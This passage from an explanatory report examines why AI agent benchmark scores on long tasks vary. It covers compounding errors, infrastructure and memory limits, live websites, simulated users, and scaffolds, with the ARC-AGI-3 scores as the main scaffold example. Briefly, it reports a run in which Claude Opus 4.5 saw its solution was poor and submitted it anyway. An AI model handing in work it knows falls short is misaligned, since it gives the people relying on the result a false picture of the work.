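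In METR's enlarged suite, a typical leading model was as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task about 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. The evidence is weak, though. When the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models has a failure rate that clearly departs from constant. The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. METR's results don't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length.

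### The same steps in a longer task

Researchers can test that assumption with artificial tasks in which only the number of steps changes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On every turn, the prompt names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so the experiment tests only whether it can keep carrying out a simple instruction.

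All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so a forecast based on the first step would have been far too optimistic.

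To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had chosen. They scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically count against later turns. Even with a fully correct history, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more mistakes caused a larger drop. A model that sees its own past mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The length of the text barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still showed self-conditioning.

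Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If the steps were independent, the per-step accuracies would be about 99.99% and 99.95%. No ordinary short test could detect that difference, even though GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4.

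However, reasoning does not remove every effect of length. In four experiments, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested two open reasoning models on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The 48-step version begins with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right less often in a 96-step version than in a 48-step version, by 31.5 percentage points.

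The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text current models can take in. When Qwen3-8B was given the last 24 steps as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to about its level on short tasks. Dividing a long job into stages might therefore help, but only if someone can check the result of each stage.

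The experiments used small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents on METR's tasks. But they show that the assumption behind the repeated-run analysis can fail. If the opening steps of long tasks are harder than the same steps in short tasks, the failure rate will seem to rise during a task even when it doesn't.

### Lost context and repaired mistakes

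Agents with tools also do worse on longer tasks. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a simulated environment for testing AI assistants, compared eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Success rates fell by 43 percentage points (95% interval 29 to 58) from the shortest to the longest tasks within a family. *InteractiveWorld* measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Counting the agent's own actions would have made failed tasks look long, because a failing agent may repeat actions until it reaches the step limit. Longer tasks within a family may also be harder for other reasons, so length alone may not have caused the whole drop.

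A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and lengthens what comes before it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web agents with success rates of 40–50% on short versions of a task fell below 10% when the same task followed a longer history of interactions, even though the information they needed was still in the text available to the model. In long software conversations, agents also re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

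The simple formula also leaves out agents' ability to repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm. It then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same as an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps and never repairs anything. A single-step test that gives the agent no chance to correct itself would miss this ability.

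People may do relatively well on long tasks because they correct their mistakes. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord calculated that a constant failure rate would reduce this to about 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% of attempts at that length succeeded. However, the data combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected mistakes.

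The number of steps can be a poor guide to how much can go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run where an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Average accuracy across all 98 actions would be a weak indicator of whether the run went well.

Some long tasks are not chains of steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 82% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes to 67% on questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggests that the number of basic steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. If so, errors have little opportunity to compound.

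### Do rankings carry over?

Even if short tasks can't predict how often a model will succeed on long ones, they might predict which model will do best, because short and long tasks often require the same abilities. *PACE* (2026), which tries to predict agent scores from cheaper tests, gives the example of software repair. Repairing software requires planning, code generation and verification, all of which simpler benchmarks measure.

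*Messier* (2026) collects agent runs from many benchmarks and uses them to estimate a single ability score for each model. Across 74 models, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's capability index, which also combines many benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and one of about 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was nearly the same when calculated separately for programming and mathematics.

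That is a strong correlation, but if abilities are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings would still disagree on one in six pairs of models. Most of those disagreements would concern models of similar ability, which are often the ones a company is choosing between. Neither ranking separates short tasks from long ones, so the correlation doesn't directly show how well success on short tasks predicts success on long ones.

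Correlations between individual agent tests are often lower. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published correlations, including a range of 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. Another study found a correlation of 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The negative figure comes from 13 data points and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so it doesn't show that good performance on one test predicts bad performance on the other.

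*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on short and very long tasks and finds that their rankings differ substantially. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from fifth or sixth place on short tasks to third or fourth on very long ones. Mistral 24B succeeded on 52.5% of medium-length tasks but 56–63% of tasks in the two longer categories. Compounding errors can't explain this improvement, so either the longer tasks were easier for this model in some other way or the results were noisy. Both explanations make the changes in rank harder to interpret.

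The ranking of the leading models can also depend on how much reliability a user needs. METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% reliability Gemini's horizon is 90 minutes and Claude's is 70. Some of this reversal may come from how METR fits its curve. Even so, the 50% horizon is a poor basis for choosing a model when a company needs dependable work on one-hour tasks.

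Rankings are more stable than absolute results. When METR enlarged its task suite, individual models' horizons changed by as much as 57%, but the seven models with both old and new figures listed stayed in the same order. This was a fairly easy test, because their horizons ranged from minutes to hours and the suites shared most of their tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly found that exponential and logistic curves gave closely matching rankings of models on a set of mathematical programming problems.

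*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested six ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks from eight agent benchmarks. The smaller sets preserved rankings better than scores. This result supports running fewer tasks from a benchmark, but not replacing its long tasks with short ones, since the selected tasks came from the same benchmark as the rest. An evaluator can use short tests to rule out much weaker models, but still needs some long runs to choose between close competitors and measure how often the chosen model succeeds.

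## Environments that change between runs

An agent's results vary from run to run partly because the model rarely writes the same text twice and partly because the agent's environment changes. Servers get busy, machines run out of memory, software packages receive updates, websites change, and a simulated customer may answer differently in each conversation.

Some of these effects are random noise. They raise a score about as often as they lower it, so an evaluator can average them out with more runs. Others are biases, which shift the score in the same direction every time. For example, if a machine has too little memory for a task, more runs will make the estimated score more precise but won't correct the bias.

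### How identical runs drift apart

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold. If a developer tests an old agent and a new one only once each, a two-point improvement may be due entirely to chance.

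Scores at temperature zero varied at least as much between runs as scores at the normal settings, even though a model at temperature zero should always choose the most likely next token and so produce the same output every time. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can slightly change how the hardware rounds its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

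Small differences matter because every token depends on all the earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. After that, one run's plan was to search for a particular piece of code, and the other's was to look through the project's source code more generally. The first run looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

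A stable total can hide much of this variation. *ReFold* (2026), a study of how agents manage their memory, ran seven set-ups twice on the same 50 tasks. In six, the number of solved tasks changed by only one to three between runs, but two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved and a similar number went the other way. The seventh set-up, which ran closest to the limit on how much text the model could take in, went from 17 solved tasks to 25.

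Companies that host models add variation that an evaluator can't see. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. They scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. The researchers fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but the hosts' model builds, server load and request routing could still change at any time.

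Time limits can turn such differences into failures. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to solve scientific tasks and ran every set-up five times. In 42% of the set-ups, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on multiple-choice astronomy questions to 72% on a task about RNA structure.

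Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, because an early difference has more time to grow. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't compare short tasks with long ones. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to recover from a poor start, which could reduce the variation.

### When extra memory makes a test easier

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. When Anthropic ran it, the scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the mismatch to how each system enforced memory limits.

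Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container exactly that amount and killed the container as soon as it used more, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The provider behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from the exact recommendation to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

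| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within noise of the baseline (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Giving runs up to about three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed at the strictest setting would have failed anyway.

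Above three times the recommended resources, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Between that level and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests.

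One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing several large data-science packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but a smaller machine runs out before the agent starts writing its solution. Other agents implement the math themselves with the standard library and succeed on either machine. The memory limit therefore affects which agent looks better, and repeating the runs on the same machine won't reveal the problem.

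Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Differences in set-up add uncertainty beyond the ordinary noise between runs.

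Memory is only one way a machine can change a score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai repaired the environments of all 89 tasks so that they would work with the coding agent Claude Code. One repair added a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

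### Software and websites that change

Terminal-Bench 2.0's designers tried to prevent changes by distributing a fixed, prebuilt copy of each environment. But the tasks had internet access, and packages, web services and pages outside the fixed copies kept changing. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team counted nine tasks with changed external dependencies. Buchanan and colleagues later counted 12 such tasks among the 28 that needed some kind of repair.

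The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten points. The 19 agents stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.958), though some moved by up to three places. Outdated software probably explains only a small part of the increase. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the change in pass rates among the repaired tasks, and the main fault in those five was a grader that rejected valid solutions.

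Changes outside the benchmark can also raise scores. In a task to fix a document's layout, a broken build left the grader with nothing to compare the agent's work against, so the grader accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Researchers can also study these effects by keeping the agents' work fixed and repeating only the grading. Ding, Tong and colleagues did this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (October 2026), using archived results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps promising versions. They ran the tests on 1,929 of its solutions to SWE-bench problems six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

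Only two of the 1,929 solutions passed in some reruns and failed in others. Another 23, or 1.2%, got the same verdict in all six reruns, but it contradicted the archived one:

- Seven changed because someone had revised the list of required tests.
- Nine changed because the tests needed a web page, which Ding and colleagues' offline system couldn't reach.
- Seven changed for unknown reasons, and these disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

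In a further check with rebuilt environments, 16 verdicts changed, but the best version of the agent and the ranking of the three systems stayed the same throughout. This was a weak test of the rankings, because the best version had solved 100 of 200 problems and the runner-up only 87.

The contrast with Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggests that most of the randomness in coding evaluations arises while the agent works, not while the tests run. Repeating the agent's work moved scores by several points, while repeating the grading hardly changed them. But the grading runs averaged only about 21 seconds, which left little time for anything to go wrong.

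Live websites change much faster than archived software. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a small model for operating computers, dropped about 48 of the 643 tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark because they had become impossible, and updated the dates in another 50. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench required agents to download a YouTube video. A solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots (Terminal-Bench team, 2025).

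An outdated task usually looks like a failure by the agent. Dong and colleagues reviewed recorded failures and attributed five of 23 from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, to the task or its environment. Search engines had stopped working, or a site required visitors to prove they were human. They found no such case among 24 failures from WorkArena, which tests agents on a business-software platform.

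In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of bias directly. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and the grader checks the agent's claims against the live pages the agent cites. When they regraded a saved set of answers, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. The answers were the same, but prices, review counts and availability had changed.

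New runs made 30 days apart and graded promptly showed no such decline, and the three agents stayed in the same order. Evaluators can therefore compare models reasonably well if they run and grade them all at the same time, as *RMSWeb* (2026) does for agents on live websites. This doesn't help a leaderboard that adds new models months later. Runs at the same time can still differ, because the agent's location and temporary changes on a site's servers also affect results (*Emergence WebVoyager*, 2026).

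The environment can change during a long run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) points out that an agent may act on information that was correct when the agent read it but is now out of date. This is rarely a problem in a 15-minute shopping task, but in a three-day one, the product the agent chose on Monday may have sold out by Wednesday. Many real jobs involve coping with such changes, so removing them all would make the test less realistic.

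### Simulated users

Some tasks also need a person for the agent to talk to. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, another language model plays the customer. Its replies vary from run to run, which adds noise, and it also differs from real customers in consistent ways.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when the conversation went wrong. An agent that relies on customers to volunteer the right details might therefore look better in simulation than it would with real customers.

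Simulated customers also break their own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found violations in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks. Success in such a run is weak evidence about the agent, because the customer may have made the task easier. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer. More runs with the same simulated customer can't correct for these problems, so evaluators need to compare the simulation with real people on at least a sample of tasks.

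### Why long runs are more exposed

If each hour carries a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run, such as a server crash, the chance that a run of *n* hours avoids one is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 99.7% for a 15-minute run but only 48% for a 72-hour run.

If the evaluator counts every run lost to an infrastructure fault as a failure, an agent that would otherwise complete 80% of its 72-hour runs scores only 39%. On 15-minute runs, the same fault rate would lower its score by about a fifth of a percentage point. Although the faults are random, they bias the score downward, and the bias grows with the length of the run. The arithmetic is the same as in Toby Ord's half-life model, with infrastructure faults in place of the agent's mistakes. At this fault rate, even an agent that never made a mistake would appear to have a half-life of 69 hours.

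Leaving out the lost runs can bias the result in the other direction. For example, an agent might succeed in half its runs, always after 24 hours, and fail in the other half, always after 72. The runs that would succeed finish without a fault 79% of the time, and those that would fail do so 48% of the time, so the success rate among finished runs is 62% instead of 50%. Restarting every lost run from the beginning until one finishes gives the same 62%, because slow failures are more likely than quick successes to be lost and restarted.

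Quotas can also bias a benchmark towards short tasks. In the experiments for *Beyond pass@1*, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after the short tasks but before the long ones. Their scores were inflated because they covered mostly easy work. The paper recommends that evaluators report the completion rate, the share of planned runs that ended without an infrastructure error.

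### Freezing the environment

The most direct remedy is to prevent the environment from changing. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs 23 real business applications on self-hosted machines, with fixed software versions, data and start-up scripts, and restores every application to its starting state before each task. Agents can still carry out long jobs, often of more than 100 steps, and nobody else can alter the data while they work. This approach requires a great deal of preparation, and it does not test whether an agent can handle the updates and surprises of a live application.

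Freezing can also introduce bias. Many benchmarks have a reference solution, and an evaluator who wants to grade without internet access may store only the packages that solution needs. A different but correct solution can then fail because its packages are missing. Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks they had picked because the problem seemed likely there. The reference solution passed on every task, but six of 15 other accepted solutions failed. All six passed once the team supplied the missing packages.

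The problem may be rare outside such cases. When Ding and colleagues tested the offline option of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, it rejected none of the 59 accepted solutions it could have affected. With so few solutions, however, the true rejection rate could still be almost 5%. Evaluators should therefore test other solutions known to be correct, as well as checking that the reference solution still passes.

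### Floors, ceilings and restarts

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed floor for memory and processing power, and a separate ceiling at which the system ends the run. The gap should be large enough for brief spikes in use but small enough that scores at the floor and the ceiling differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Other benchmarks may need a different ratio, so evaluators have to do test runs at several settings before the real evaluation.

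Buchanan and colleagues instead require resource limits of at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the grader use. This rule takes less work to check because it needs no agent runs, but it guarantees only that the task is possible. An agent whose valid solution uses more memory may still fail.

When a run breaks down despite such precautions, the evaluator can start it again. The developers of Fara-7B do this with a fresh browser and no memory of the earlier attempt. Restarting is cheap on short web tasks but expensive on long ones. According to *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 software tasks that take agents several hours, a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set of runs tens of thousands. If the fault rate is 1% per hour and the evaluator always restarts from the beginning, each completed 72-hour run takes about 106 hours of running time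 on average.

Discarding broken runs takes less work but loses data. *DynSTEER* (2026) began with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and removed those whose environments failed to load, which left 39. Before analysing why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of their runs because of infrastructure failures.

Saving the run at regular intervals avoids most of the lost work. With a saved copy every hour, the 72-hour run would need less than 73 hours on average, not counting the time spent saving and restoring. Regular saving would also remove most of the bias towards quick runs, because slow runs would resume instead of starting over.

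A complete copy is difficult to make, though. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that it must include the memory of running programs as well as the files. Some popular coding agents restore only the files, so they lose any running program, such as a debugging session. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves both, including the memory of an open browser. Even with this system, a restored run may not continue exactly as the original would have, because the state of outside services isn't saved. The system also closes existing network connections, so the agent's programs have to open new ones.

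### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its version numbers

Terminal-Bench 4.0 applies Anthropic's approach to a whole benchmark. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time.

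The new limits reduced timeouts and errors, but they don't suit every model equally. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Generous limits also make the score a weaker measure of how efficiently an agent works. Terminal-Bench Challenges, a separate set of large software tasks, has no limits on time, memory or processing power (Terminal-Bench team, 2026).

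Repairs like these raise the question of what to do with older results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 answers it with a three-part version number:

| Part of the number that increases | What changed | Older results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Tasks, prompts, data, tools or the agent's resources | Rerun the agents |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The grader, for example a test that was too strict | Regrade the saved work |
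| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, or a package that now has a fixed version | Keep the scores |

Evaluators need to rerun an agent after a change only if the change could have affected what the agent did. If the agent had less memory or different instructions in the original run, they can't tell from its saved work what it would have done under the new conditions. If only the grader changed, they can regrade the saved work. This saves a lot of time on long tasks, since repeating the tests may take only seconds, but evaluators can do it only if they have kept the final state of every run.

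The rule for packages is less convincing. Fixing a package's version stops it from changing again, but some older runs may have used a different version, and their scores stay on the leaderboard. Rerunning the affected tasks with one or two agents would show whether the difference matters.

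## Dependence on the scaffold around the model

Even in a stable environment, the same model can get very different scores in different scaffolds. A language model only takes in text or images and writes text. The scaffold turns that text into actions and determines the model's next input. It does little of this for a single question, but after two days of work, nearly all the information the model has about the first day has come through the scaffold.

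### What a scaffold does during a long run

Most scaffolds are built around a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. ReAct, one of the scaffolds METR uses, does little more than run this loop.

On a long run, the conversation eventually exceeds the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold can then delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Suppose an agent spends a morning debugging and finds that the database is not causing the fault. After truncation, it may test the database again, whereas a good summary would preserve the finding.

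Scaffolds can also keep information outside the conversation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play puzzle games and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the context window fills up. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes a scaffold with a memory for facts, a library of small programs, and sub-agents that handle parts of the job in separate conversations. A sub-agent can read fifty files and report back in a paragraph, which keeps the files' contents out of the main agent's context window.

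Triframe, METR's other main scaffold, uses sub-agents for every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

A scaffold also has to handle routine failures. If one in a thousand requests to the model times out and the scaffold never retries, an agent that makes 2,000 requests has only a 14% chance of getting through the run. One retry per failure raises that chance to 99.8%. The scaffold also affects when a run ends. Usually the model submits its work when it judges the task complete, and the scaffold's instructions affect how easily it gives up.

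A model needs almost nothing from its scaffold to answer a GPQA-Diamond question, so it would do as well in a scaffold with poor memory as in one with excellent memory.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

Anthropic has optimised the scaffold of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its own models, and OpenAI has done the same with Codex. Some people therefore suspected that METR's plainer scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

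Neither company's scaffold did significantly better than the one it was compared with. METR compared the time horizons in many random resamplings of its data, where two equally good scaffolds would each lead about half the time. Claude Code led ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex led Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was, if anything, weaker than Triframe.

METR's comparison was fair to the commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR inspected tasks on which they had done much worse than its own, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Since METR looked for errors only where Claude Code or Codex had done badly, this check was very unlikely to lower their scores. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

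The run records suggest why features that help programmers may not help in a test. Users of these products often check in on the work, but METR's tests had no user to do so. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Claude Code's instructions encourage to-do lists for long tasks, and in one run Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

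The comparison could have missed a moderate difference because both models' horizons have wide intervals. Those horizons were also only a few hours long, so the result provides little evidence about runs of several days. The best scaffold may also depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Epoch AI's results on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, changed noticeably with the scaffold.

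### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of forgetting

The effect can be far larger when a scaffold removes something the model relies on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of coloured squares and chooses an action, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players, and 100% means it matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

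ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action, but the scaffold discarded this reasoning once the model had acted. On the next turn, the model received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again.

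The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 squares, so at one character per square the conversation could hold only about 40 grids. In longer games, the agent therefore lost its first observations as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

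In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 38% to 95.35% on the public games with a scaffold called Schema. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated because the team replayed every game that had scored below 80, this time at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. These second attempts are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

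When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two set-ups. It calls them harnesses, though they do the job of scaffolds. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost (to the nearest $1,000) at each level of reasoning effort:

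| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter performed better and was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. Effort appeared to matter enormously in the Standard results, but it made almost no difference with the adapter.

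The Standard score is oddly higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the scaffold keeps, but ARC Prize's results don't test this.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Contrary to the headline, the score depended heavily on both the harness and the model. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38% on the public games. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

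### When the ranking changes

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, it scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Two other leading models also did much better with an adapter:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
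| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. It is probably the adapter score, since it is far above Fable's Standard score and the table's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

If so, Fable leads GPT-6 Astra by 11 points in the Standard set-up and trails it by two with the adapter. The two-point gap is too small to mean much, because Astra's own adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across levels of effort, and Fable's score falls inside that range. All three models score close to the maximum with the adapter, so those results don't distinguish them well. The differences are clear in the Standard results, but those scores also depend on how well a model copes without memory it would normally have.

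The differences in the last column don't show that the Standard harness was particularly unfair to Gemini either, because Fable had only 19 points left to gain, while Argon had 50. With the adapter, Fable gained 88% of the points it had left to gain, Argon 95% and Astra all of them.

The scaffold's share of the variation in scores depends heavily on which models are compared. In an analysis of variance of these six scores, the scaffold accounts for 74% of the variation, the model for 14%, and the interaction between them for 12%. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores from OpenAI's experiment, 13.3% and 38.3%, changes the scaffold's share to 25% and the model's to 72%, though this calculation is rough because those two scores come from the public games. Scaffolds will tend to look more important in a study of only the leading models than in one that includes weak models.

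### Does the effect grow with task length?

There are good reasons to expect the scaffold to matter more as runs get longer. Truncation has no effect until the conversation exceeds the limit. Discarding a model's reasoning doesn't affect its first action, but the agent loses more as it learns more. OpenAI found that compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol retain what it had learned in longer runs.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of task length. The ARC-AGI-3 games differ from science questions in many ways besides length, and METR reported one overall result for each pairing of model and scaffold, without separating short tasks from long ones. A cleaner experiment would run several scaffolds on short and long versions of the same task and check whether their scores differ more on the long versions.

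The effect could also shrink as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an elaborate scaffold to score above 90% on the public games, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on ARC Prize's semi-private games with little more than a working memory. Better models may do some of the planning and checking that designers used to build into scaffolds, but they will still need a way to keep information when a run exceeds the context window.

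### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

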